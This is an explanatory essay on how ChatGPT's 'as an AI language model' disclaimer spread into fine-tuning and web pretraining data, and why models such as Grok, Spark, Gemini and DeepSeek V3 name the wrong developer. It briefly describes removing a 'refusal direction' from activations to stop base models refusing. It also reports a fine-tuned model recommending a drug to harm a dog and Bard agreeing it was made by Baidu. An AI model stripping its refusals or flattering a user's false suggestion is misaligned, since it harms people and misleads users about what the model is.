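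Knowledge didn't improve in the same way. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 17 before imitation and 10 afterwards. The 13-billion-parameter version fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data didn't improve results on coding or a broad exam-style test either, but a larger base model did. The models improved at factual questions only when the researchers trained them on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same type, which raised the smaller model's score to 22 and the larger one's to 27.

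In one example, the researchers asked how one machine-learning technique improves on another. ChatGPT and the best model they had trained on its answers both gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the trained model's was completely wrong.

The student models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. Gudibande and colleagues gave them the opening words of texts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and found that the output became less toxic as they added imitation data. They attribute this to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT did. OpenAI's models often used the disclaimer in refusals, so a developer who wanted the refusals would have got the wording too.

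The disclaimer doesn't fit neatly into either style or knowledge. "I cannot browse the web" is a factual statement, but a student model learns it from examples the same way it learns to use lists. The Decoder reports that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that a student trained to answer a question whose answer it doesn't know may learn to answer whether or not it knows. By the same reasoning, a student trained on answers that deny an ability may learn to deny that ability even if it has it.

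### Why so little training is enough

Style may transfer quickly because it depends on relatively few tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured this by comparing base models with chatbots built on them. The chatbot answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chatbot's next token.

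Llama 2 and Meta's chat version of it had the same most probable token at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Lin and colleagues called a position "shifted" if the chatbot's token was not among the base model's top three. Only about 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in each of the three pairs they compared, including Llama 2 and Vicuna. The tokens at these positions were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and safety warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Shifts were more common near the start of an answer, where ChatGPT usually put its disclaimer.

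A small share of shifted tokens can have a large effect, because each token changes the context for the next. Once a chatbot has written "As an AI language", even a base model may well continue with "model". Under Lin and colleagues' method, a disclaimer of a dozen words might contain only one or two shifted tokens, because the base model would have predicted the rest anyway. So fine-tuning mainly has to make the first few words more likely.

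Lin and colleagues also showed that a base model can adopt an assistant's style without any fine-tuning. They placed a general description of a helpful assistant and three example answers before each question. One example gave constructive advice and ethical warnings in response to a question about torturing a friend who had stolen money. With this prompt, the smallest Llama 2 model's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5. ChatGPT assigned these scores, so they may partly reflect a preference for answers that resemble its own.

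Training on a few examples can have a similar effect. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, most of them from online forums and how-to articles. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. Only 13 of the examples contained a full or partial refusal of a harmful request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. When they added 30 sample conversations, the share of excellent replies in longer chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. If so few examples can change a model's behaviour, a dataset like Vicuna's would not need many disclaimers to teach a model to use them.

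That inference has limits, because Zhou and colleagues chose their examples carefully and trained the model on them several times, whereas the disclaimers in ShareGPT were scattered among tens of thousands of other conversations. The 13 refusals also worked less well when a request's harmful purpose was implicit. In one test, a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog, and the model recommended a drug and explained how to use it.

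Studies from 2026 give more direct evidence about the phrase itself. At the rates Šekrst measured, "as an AI language model" would occur roughly 1,100 times in all of OLMo 2's pretraining data and 1,700 times in its fine-tuning examples. Because the fine-tuning set is far smaller, the phrase is more than 9,000 times as concentrated there. After fine-tuning, the model was much more likely to continue the disclaimer with a denial of feelings.

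Šekrst's test started from the disclaimer's opening words, so it doesn't show how often the model would produce them unprompted. Maczan's comparison of small open models does show how often disclaimers appear without that prompt. The fine-tuned models used them far more often than the base models did, and more often with the chat template than without it. Their frequency therefore depends partly on the conversation format, as we would expect from the training objective. Neither study establishes that ChatGPT wrote the fine-tuning examples.

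### Human writers

People may have written some of those examples, as they wrote many of ChatGPT's own training conversations. Developers who write their own answers instead of using ChatGPT's face the same questions about the weather and share prices, and they can easily arrive at similar wording.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the answers to 200 of their training prompts themselves, in a uniform tone they thought suitable for an AI assistant. The resulting model also made claims about its limits. When a user asked it to order a pizza, it gave a link and explained that it could not place the order because it did not have the user's credit card details. But it didn't always keep to the role of an assistant. In its answer about the neighbour's dog, it claimed to have used the drug on dogs before. DeepMind wrote Sparrow's identity rules to prevent claims of that kind.

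A collection of conversations that a user uploaded to Hugging Face contains closer matches to ChatGPT's phrase. An answer to a request for a share price includes "as an AI assistant I don't have access to real-time information", and an answer to "Who are you?" begins "I am an AI language model developed by Meta." Misspellings such as "assit" and "dealth penalty" suggest that people typed the answers, since chatbots rarely make such mistakes. ChatGPT is also unlikely to have written that Meta developed it, although a person could have copied ChatGPT's sentence and changed the company.

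The collection may be related to LIMA. Several of the LIMA researchers worked at Meta, and one of the prompts asks for the abstract of a paper about fine-tuning a chatbot on 1,000 carefully curated examples, as LIMA did. But these clues don't establish where the collection came from, and anyone can upload an altered or mixed dataset. The official release, GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA*, has 1,030 training examples and records a source for each. Before using the uploaded answers as evidence of human authorship, a reader would need to find the same answers in that release and check their recorded source.

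## How the disclaimer entered web text and pretraining data

A model can learn ChatGPT's disclaimer even if its developer never collected answers directly from ChatGPT. Someone pastes an answer into a review or an article without reading it, and the page goes online. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, stores a copy. The page passes the developer's quality filters, and a base model learns to predict its words. xAI gave this explanation when Grok repeated a refusal that mentioned OpenAI.

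The disclaimer's early spread across the web is well documented because anyone can search for pasted copies. It is much harder to show that base models picked up ChatGPT's manner from this text.

### Reviews and tweets

In April 2023 several people searched websites for the disclaimer. Willison (2023), in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"*, reported on 17 April that searching Twitter for the phrase turned up hundreds of bot accounts. Four days later a Twitter user searched Amazon for it and found reviews and product descriptions that ChatGPT seemed to have written. According to Know Your Meme, The Verge covered the Amazon findings on 25 April and added its own screenshot of tweets containing the phrase.

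Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet* quotes some of the reviews. One, for a waist trimmer, began "Yes, as an AI language model, I can definitely write a positive product review". The reviewer had evidently copied ChatGPT's whole reply, including its agreement to do the task. Another review, for foam rings for game controllers, stated that an AI language model has no personal experience of products, but still gave a negative opinion. The same account posted five reviews that day.

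An online researcher who posts as Conspirador Norteño uncovered a network of 59,645 Twitter accounts, the largest number in the Vice article. These accounts had posted a different sentence, "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content", which doesn't mention AI. The figure shows that ChatGPT's refusals reached Twitter in bulk, but it is not a count of the disclaimer.

### News sites

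NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a more systematic search. Anchorage Daily News' *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024) reports that NewsGuard editor McKenzie Sadeghi and a colleague noticed ChatGPT's error messages in tweets that April and started looking for them elsewhere.

For *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023), analysts searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring service for phrases that chatbots often produce. They then looked for more of these phrases on each site they found, and ran articles through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They listed 49 sites in seven languages, and Bloomberg independently reviewed the list, according to The Japan Times (2023).

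All 49 sites had published at least one article containing a phrase such as "as an AI language model" or "my cutoff date in September 2021". The analysts found these sites by searching for such phrases, so other AI-written news sites may not contain them. Still, the examples show how little of the text anyone read before publishing it. CountyLocalNews.com ran a headline that began "Death News" and continued with ChatGPT's refusal to write about a vaccine conspiracy theory, including the disclaimer. Dozens of articles on BestBudgetUSA.com contained remarks about what the chatbot could not do, such as write 1,500 words, followed by a summary of a CNN report.

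NewsGuard's list has since grown to 3,749 sites in 16 languages, according to the June 2026 update of *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. The increase from 49 is a poor measure of how often the disclaimer appears, because a site can now be listed without any leftover chatbot phrases. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a detection system built with Pangram Labs, which makes software for recognising AI-written text. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that the software flags sites with a significant share of AI-written content, and analysts then remove the false positives. Leftover chatbot phrases still count as evidence that nobody is supervising a site.

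### Academic papers

Researchers pasted it too. In August 2023 a tweet showing the phrase in a list of Google Scholar results received more than 71,000 likes.

*Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) describes Academ-AI, a dataset built from this kind of search. Glynn searched Google Scholar for phrases including "as an AI language model", "certainly, here are" and "don't have access to real-time", and added cases from a list kept by Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers. Glynn checked every result by hand and excluded papers whose context justified the phrase, such as studies of chatbots.

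The first 500 cases consisted of 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Of these, 43 (8.6%) contained a statement that the writer was a language model. Far more, 49.0%, contained a reference to the date when the chatbot's knowledge ended or was last updated. About 32% contained an opening such as "Certainly, here is", and 11.6% contained "Regenerate response", a button label that authors had copied along with ChatGPT's answer.

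One of the 43 was a surgical case report about a four-month-old girl. Its closing summary broke off mid-sentence and continued "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information", before the chatbot identified itself as an AI language model. The journal later withdrew the paper.

By the time of Glynn's analysis, journals had corrected or retracted only 15 of the 500 papers. In at least one case, the journal published a correction but left the chatbot's words in the article. Most of these papers therefore stayed online unchanged, where crawlers could collect them.

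### What a phrase search misses and what it wrongly includes

Searches for leftover phrases find only AI-written text that nobody proofread. Sadeghi told the Anchorage Daily News that there was probably much more AI-written text without error messages. Filippo Menczer, who studies social media at Indiana University, told Vice that such slips were a very small tip of the iceberg.

In the 2023 study of health queries, about 9% of ChatGPT's answers opened with a disclaimer of this type. If one in ten people who pasted such an answer left the disclaimer in, the phrase would appear in 0.9% of pasted answers, or roughly one in 110. The one-in-ten figure is invented to illustrate how many pasted answers a search for the phrase could miss. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis by Andrew Gray, who looked instead at words such as "intricate"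 and "noteworthy". Gray found signs of possible AI involvement in about 1% of scientific articles published in 2023, far more than the few hundred cases in Academ-AI.

Phrase searches also return pages that chatbots didn't write. When Vice searched Twitter, it found many people posting ChatGPT's refusals as a joke, along with openly labelled bots. On Amazon, someone posted an AI's reply about their own book and said where it came from. A meme that Elon Musk reposted in February 2023 contains a long version of the disclaimer, and news stories about the phenomenon also quote the disclaimer.

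News stories and other pages that quote the disclaimer are errors in a count of spam, but they count as much as spam in pretraining because a base model learns to predict the words on a page whoever wrote them. It may learn different things from the two, though. A content farm's article contains the disclaimer without explaining it, whereas a news story usually mentions that ChatGPT produces it, which can lead the model to associate the phrase with that name. Counting the phrase therefore shows fairly directly how often the disclaimer could appear in a base model's training data, but it is a poor way to estimate how much text chatbots have written.

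### How a page gets into a training set

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a small nonprofit since 2008. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) describes it as one of the most important sources of training data since 2020. The archive covers only a small part of the web. The nonprofit adds a new snapshot roughly once a month and can only store public pages, so sites that require a login or payment are probably underrepresented. A disclaimer on an open content farm was therefore more likely to reach a training set than one in a subscription journal.

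Developers rarely publish how they process the snapshots, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented each step in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Their dataset, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. They extracted the main text of each page, leaving out most menus and other standard page text, and then applied a series of filters. They did not test chatbot text against each filter, but the rules show whether a typical ChatGPT article would pass.

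| Filter | What it removes | A pasted ChatGPT article in English |
|---|---|---|
| Address list | Pages on known adult sites | Passes on an ordinary site |
| Language | Pages that a classifier scores below 0.65 for English | Passes |
| Layout | Pages where 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation, or at least 67% are shorter than 30 characters | Passes, since it consists mostly of full sentences |
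| Repetition | Pages where repeated lines make up at least 10% of the characters | Usually passes |
| Listed phrases | Pages containing "lorem ipsum" (dummy text), and lines about JavaScript or cookie policies | Passes, since no chatbot phrase is on the list |
| Near-duplicates | All but one of a group of very similar pages in the same snapshot | Passes unless another page copies most of it |

These filters target broken, repetitive or badly formatted pages, and ChatGPT's prose is none of those. The "lorem ipsum" rule is a phrase filter, so Penedo and colleagues could easily have added the disclaimer to it. Some developers were already filtering the disclaimer out of fine-tuning data.

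The near-duplicate filter might look like an obstacle, since the disclaimer is itself a repeated sentence, but it compares whole pages. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and estimates s, the share of these sequences that two pages have in common. The probability that it treats the pages as duplicates is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

If s is 0.75, the probability is 77%. Two 400-word articles that share only a 12-word disclaimer have eight sequences in common out of about 784, so s is about 0.01 and the probability is practically zero. The filter would remove most identical copies of a spam page but leave the disclaimer in articles that otherwise differ.

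A page can also enter the dataset more than once. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, but models trained on the result did worse than models trained on data deduplicated one snapshot at a time. They chose the second method, so an article still online six months later may be included again from a later snapshot.

The FineWeb team also built a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, by keeping only pages that a classifier rated as educational. This removed 92% of the text, probably including most fake reviews and celebrity news. But a ChatGPT-written explanation of photosynthesis could have scored well, even with a disclaimer at the top.

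### Chatbot phrases in FineWeb

The same researchers looked for signs of ChatGPT in their snapshots and published the result in Hugging Face's blog post *FineWeb*. They knew of no reliable way to detect AI-written text, so they measured how often seven words and phrases appeared: "intertwined", "certainly!", "delve", "dive into", "rich tapestry", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model".

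The combined frequency stayed roughly constant up to the snapshot labelled 2023-14, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply. This suggests that the amount of AI-written text increased, since the frequency should otherwise have stayed about the same. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as ChatGPT had been public for only a few months when the rise began.

This measurement shows chatbot text entering Common Crawl but is weak evidence about the disclaimer. Only one of the seven items is a self-disclaimer, and it is not the most famous wording. People also write "delve" and "dive into" without a chatbot's help, so these probably account for much of the total. The combined figure could have risen steeply even if the disclaimer had become rarer. The dataset is public, so anyone could settle this by counting the disclaimer separately.

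Hugging Face also considered whether the new text affected model quality. For each snapshot, the researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens, for a total of 192 models, and compared their scores on standard tests. Models trained on the most recent snapshots did well. The researchers wondered whether AI-written text was partly responsible, but concluded only that it did not seem to cause drastic harm. They cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

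The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI-written text, because snapshots differ in many other ways. Among the older snapshots, some produced much better models than others, for reasons the researchers couldn't find. A better experiment would train one model on a full snapshot and another on the same snapshot with the suspected chatbot pages removed. The tests also covered areas such as common sense and school knowledge, not what a model says about itself. A base model could score well on all of them and still claim to be ChatGPT, so a developer who relied on such scores would have had no reason to remove the disclaimer.

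### Measurements up to 2026

Chatbot text has continued to accumulate on the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that in July 2026 one in ten web pages in its sample showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The study puts the share at more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release.

Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran all 490,000 through Pangram's AI-text detector. Many developers start from Common Crawl when they assemble training data. On .com sites, the share of pages flagged as AI-generated rose from 4.7% in the second half of 2024 to about 9.4% in early 2026. It was about half that on .org sites and only around 1% on .edu and .gov sites. The detector makes mistakes in both directions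 on individual pages, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single result.

Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* tracks 27 words and phrases, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. They appeared about 12 times per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 and 21 times in the second half, roughly when the increase appears in FineWeb. The rate reached 28 in late 2025 and then fell to 26.

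The list doesn't include the disclaimer, which has probably followed a different trend. ChatGPT now uses it less often, so a page written with AI in 2026 is less likely to contain it than one written in 2023. However, the 2023 pages remain in older snapshots that developers can still train on, so new base models could keep learning the disclaimer even if nobody published it again.

### Whether base models absorbed ChatGPT's manner

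The disclaimer is rare even in recent pretraining data, but a model can still learn it, because in pretraining, as in fine-tuning, a model learns how likely a phrase is in each context. If the training text contains only a few passages in which someone asks an AI for its opinion, and many of the replies open with the disclaimer, the model can learn to use it when asked for an opinion, however many trillions of other tokens the data contains.

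The best-known test of whether base models behave like ChatGPT is *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024), which gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chatbots built on them. The paper counted an answer as a refusal if it started with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chatbots refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

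Two of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data could contain its answers. The third, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, but it also refused about half of the harmful requests. ChatGPT's answers on the web therefore can't be the only reason base models refuse.

The refusals differed in style, though. Many of Qwen's and Gemma's resembled a chatbot's. LLaMA's were short and blunt, and some included claims that it did not understand or could not help. Vicuna, the chatbot made by training LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, gave long, moralising explanations. We would expect this if models can learn to refuse from ordinary human writing, but the polite, wordy style of refusing came from ChatGPT.

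Kissane and colleagues also compared how the models work internally. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". If r is this direction, scaled to length one, they could remove it from any activation c by calculating

c′ = c − (c · r)r

Removing the direction almost stopped the Qwen and Gemma base models from refusing, as it had with chatbots in earlier work. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. Removing the direction did not work on the LLaMA base model, which suggests that its refusals depend on a less unified mechanism.

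Kissane and colleagues mention that Qwen and Gemma may have learned to refuse like chatbots from web pages, but say they have not established this. LLaMA 1 is an older and less capable model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its blunt refusals may reflect its limited ability rather than the absence of ChatGPT from its data.

Readers of the post also objected that the newer base models may not have learned only from the web. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen 2, that model's pretraining data included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, Alibaba deliberately included chatbot-style text in its pretraining data. The Qwen base model could handle the hidden markers of a chat template, which supports this explanation because those markers are rare on ordinary web pages. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining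 data, which could also have made refusals more likely.

The same discussion includes a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, in which Šekrst counted no instances of the phrase. Pythia still refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described a polite and helpful AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were confused or claimed incapacity. Describing an assistant was enough to make the model refuse, without any examples of ChatGPT's stock sentence. One commenter suggested that the web was already full of people writing that they couldn't help because they didn't know how.

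None of these tests measured how often a base model calls itself ChatGPT. They also counted "As an AI" together with "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", so the refusal rates are not disclaimer rates. Maczan's comparison is more relevant because small base models sometimes produced a disclaimer when the prompt invited them to describe themselves. This shows that a model can produce disclaimers before its developer gives it any chat training, but not whether it learned them from stray web pages or from chatbot transcripts that the developer had added to the training data.

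In Šekrst's test of the OLMo 2 base model, the model strongly favoured "access" over "feelings" as the thing an AI language model doesn't have. The disclaimers that people accidentally publish seem to have a similar slant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for an article or a literature review is likely to get a remark about missing data, whereas a remark about missing feelings usually answers a question about ChatGPT itself, which few people would paste into a paper. If so, models would learn mainly the claims about limited information from web text, and more of the denials of an inner life from fine-tuning. The evidence is thin, because "access" is a natural continuation anyway. A developer could test the idea by training two base models on the same snapshots, with every page containing the disclaimer removed from one set, and then prompting both models to describe themselves.

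## Why models name the wrong developer

Web pages that contain ChatGPT's disclaimer often contain OpenAI's name too, in phrases such as "trained by OpenAI". If another developer trains a model on those pages, the model can learn to say that OpenAI made it, as well as to repeat the disclaimer.

A model can get the right name from its system prompt or from identity data, which are training examples that teach it its own name and developer. According to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, a model with neither falls back on patterns from its pretraining text, which refers to many other models.

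Those patterns rarely lead to the right answer. A model's pretraining ends before its release, so the web text it learns from can't include conversations in which people asked it who made it. That text may include conversations with the developer's earlier models, if there are any. During 2023, people also published many of ChatGPT's answers online. A new chatbot without identity data could therefore name OpenAI even if its developer had never used ChatGPT.

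The language of the question can change which developer a model names. For example, a model's training text might contain 1,100 passages in which someone asks a chatbot who made it, 1,000 in English and 100 in Chinese. The answer is OpenAI in 700 of the English passages and Baidu, the Chinese search company, in 60 of the Chinese ones. Baidu is not the answer in any other passage, so it makes up only about 5% of all the answers. But the model learns how likely each name is in its context, so it will give Baidu a probability of about 60% after a question in Chinese.

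Chance also affects the answer. Chat software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A model that assigns a 60% probability to "OpenAI" and 40% to its own developer's name will therefore give different answers to people who ask the same question.

### Grok and OpenAI's policy

xAI released Grok to selected users of X, formerly Twitter, in November 2023. The following month an X user, Jax Winterbourne, tried to get it to modify malware. According to the Daily Dot, Grok refused on the grounds that the request "goes against OpenAI's use case policy". Another user asked how to report a redundant answer, and Grok gave the email address of OpenAI's support team.

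Neither user had asked who made Grok. The request about malware resembled requests that ChatGPT refused, and some of ChatGPT's refusals mentioned OpenAI's policies. Once Grok had begun a similar refusal, "OpenAI's" was a likely continuation. A developer who tested a model only by asking "who made you?" could miss this error, because identity data might correct the direct answer but leave the wrong company's name in a stock refusal.

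Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, gave the company's explanation on 9 December 2023. "The web is full of ChatGPT outputs", he wrote, and xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on a large amount of web data. He called the problem very rare and promised that future versions would not have it. He also said that xAI had used no OpenAI code. The Hindu reported this as a reply to users who suspected xAI of training Grok on OpenAI's codebase.

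Babuschkin's explanation is plausible, because Hugging Face's counts of chatbot phrases in web crawls had been rising steeply since that spring and Grok's refusal sounds like one of ChatGPT's. But his denial about code doesn't rule out deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers, which can teach a model the refusal without its developer using any of OpenAI's software. xAI released no training data that would let outsiders check whether the refusals came from web pages or from a collection of ChatGPT's answers. Many users remained sceptical. OpenAI posted a screenshot of Grok's reply with the comment "We have a lot in common", and Musk replied that OpenAI had taken its training data from X.

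### Spark, Gemini and the language of the question

iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, had run into the same problem seven months earlier. It launched its Spark model on 6 May 2023 as a challenger to ChatGPT, as TechNode's *iFlytek unveils large language model claims it outperforms ChatGPT* (2023) reports. Four days later a user of the Chinese forum V2EX posted a conversation with it in English. In that post, whose title means "iFlytek's Spark seems to be using Microsoft's API", charlieethan (2023), in *科大讯飞的星火,貌似用的是微软的 API*, asked which company had developed Spark and where to find its documentation. "I am developed by Microsoft", Spark replied, and it linked to Microsoft's developer site.

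One user's post is weak evidence, but other users had similar experiences with a different name. *I'm Spartacus* describes an exchange in which Spark appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it. When the user asked about its API, Spark gave a link to OpenAI's developer pages. People speculated that iFlytek had rebranded ChatGPT.

iFlytek denied this and attributed the similarity to widely used datasets, naming ImageNet and Common Crawl as examples. ImageNet can't be the source, because it is a collection of labelled photographs. Common Crawl could be. OpenAI's developer pages were public before ChatGPT existed, and many programmers had linked to them, so a model that learned from crawled pages could easily associate a request for an AI company's documentation with OpenAI's address. The same reasoning would explain the answer about Microsoft, which has published documentation for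 AI services for years. iFlytek has since fixed the problem, according to *I'm Spartacus*.

In December 2023, soon after Google opened Gemini Pro to developers, a user of the Chinese social network Weibo asked the model in Chinese who it was. It replied that it was Baidu's Wenxin model and named Baidu's founder, Li Yanhong, as its own founder. 21CTO's *Why Did Google's Gemini‑Pro Claim to Be Baidu's Model in Chinese Chats?* describes the exchange, which took place on Poe, a website that offers many developers' models.

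21CTO reports that Gemini behaved the same way on Vertex AI, Google's own service for businesses, as it did on Poe. This makes an error by Poe an unlikely explanation. The Poe result alone would prove little about Gemini, because an intermediary can add a system prompt or send the question to another model by mistake. The 21CTO article is a republished summary of other reports and includes no explanation from Google.

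Wenxin was among the best-known Chinese chatbots that year, so Chinese web pages probably contained many of its answers and articles about it. If Google taught Gemini Pro to identify itself using mainly English examples, that training may not have carried over fully to Chinese. This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require access to Gemini's training data.

A conversation can also reinforce a wrong answer, as happened with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. When a user asked in Chinese, "Are you developed by Baidu?", Bard answered yes. It then denied that Google had developed it, and it still named Baidu when the user repeated the question in English. The first question had supplied Baidu's name, and chatbots often agree with what a user suggests. Each reply then became part of the text that Bard was continuing, so naming Baidu again fitted the conversation better than a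 correction. Someone who started a new conversation in English might have got the right answer.

### DeepSeek V3 calls itself ChatGPT

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* reports that the model answered "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture" when a user asked what model it was. On 27 December the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked the same question eight times. V3 answered that it was ChatGPT five times and gave its own name the other three.

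Beyer thought the split gave a rough idea of part of DeepSeek's training data. But with only eight answers, the true rate at which the model called itself ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere between about 24% and 91%. Fine-tuning also changes how often a model gives each name, so even an exact rate would not equal the share of ChatGPT's answers in the training text.

The three correct answers probably came from identity data that DeepSeek included in training, because almost nothing on the web could have linked a chatbot to the name "DeepSeek-V3" before the release. There was probably too little of this data to outweigh what the model had learned about ChatGPT.

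DeepSeek described V3's training data in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a *Nature* paper about its R1 model, which is built on the V3 base model. The company wrote that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for training. But it had noticed that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It also stated that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining.

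Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers, responding to the paper's referees, said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model, like most, was trained on the web and so would have taken in any AI-generated text there.

DeepSeek's account resembles xAI's, but DeepSeek mentions OpenAI's answers to explain how the base model might have gained knowledge from other models, not to explain the wrong name. It still makes the wrong name less surprising, because a base model trained on many of OpenAI's answers would have learned to connect chatbots with ChatGPT. But the description of the pretraining data doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not correct this before users spoke to the model.

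### How common the error is in 2026

Models still often name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models did so. *I'm Spartacus* found a similar share, about one in four, among 27 models in 2024.

In a smaller, more recent test, *The Self-Assessment* (September 2026), The Stochastic Parrot asked 23 models which company had made them, and five named the wrong company on the first attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro named Claude, Anthropic's model, all three times it was asked. Grok 4.7 named xAI twice and Claude once. MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, gave three different names, none of them its own.

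AI software runs The Stochastic Parrot, and the article lists a Claude model as its judge, so these results need independent confirmation. The outlet states that every response came from the model it had requested, which addresses the worry about intermediaries that arose with Poe. Three attempts are also very few, since a model that named Claude half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of naming it all three times.

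These shares don't measure how often ordinary users see a wrong name. A developer's own chat product usually has a system prompt that identifies the model, so the error mostly appears when people reach the model another way, such as through a programming interface. The shares also give every model equal weight, however many users it has.

### Indirect questions in STEMMA

*STEMMA*, a study from August 2026, expected most models to do well if asked directly who made them, so it tested 16 models with 12 prompts that asked the question indirectly. In one, the user describes a museum exhibit about the model fifty years from now, and the model has to finish a recorded sentence that begins "This creation was developed by". In another, the user is a detective in a low-budget film looking for the organisation behind the model. Most of the prompts came with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant",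 which doesn't name a developer.

Three AI agents ran each test:

1. A probing agent sent the prompt to the model.
2. A reviewer agent checked whether the reply revealed an identity. If it didn't, the probing agent asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the one before.
3. A judge agent read the whole conversation and compared the model's claims with a list of facts about it.

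The judge could give four verdicts: a correct identity, a wrong identity that the model stated directly, a wrong identity that it hedged or gave as part of a role, and no clear identity. The researchers held ten conversations for each prompt, or 120 per model. Models that can't read images had 90, because three of the prompts included a picture.

The study's strict error rate is the share of all conversations in which the model directly stated a wrong identity.

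| Model | Developer | Strict error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba | 74% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 11% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | OpenAI | Near zero |
| Grok-4.1-fast | xAI | Near zero |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | Near zero |

A lenient rate, which also counts hedged and role-played answers, reached 96% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 92% for Qwen3.5-Plus. This rate is harder to interpret because a model that picks OpenAI when asked which company a film detective would accuse may only be writing a plausible scene.

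Even the strict rates do not measure how often a model would answer a plain "who made you?" wrongly, because the researchers designed the prompts to cause errors and counted a conversation as wrong if it contained a false direct claim, even if it also contained a correct one. The judge was another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand, they found that it had not consistently separated direct claims from hedged ones, which is the distinction between the strict and lenient rates.

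The high rates suggest that identity training can be narrow. A model may have seen thousands of examples of "Who are you?" and none about museums. The museum prompt also gives the model a sentence to finish, much as pretraining does, so the model may finish it with names that followed similar words on the web. This would explain why a model could answer a direct question correctly and still name another company when given the museum prompt.

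Alibaba's and Moonshot's rates fell sharply between versions. The researchers suspect that the newer versions had stronger identity training, but they have not verified this. Their guess is reasonable because a developer can add identity data between versions much more easily than it can replace the pretraining text. Older models can also do well. Llama 3.3, released in 2024, had a rate near zero.

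### Whether Claude has replaced ChatGPT as the false name

In the best-known incidents of 2023 and 2024, the false name was usually OpenAI or ChatGPT. ByteDance's Seed model, for instance, identified itself as ChatGPT. The names are more varied now, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the most common in *STEMMA*.

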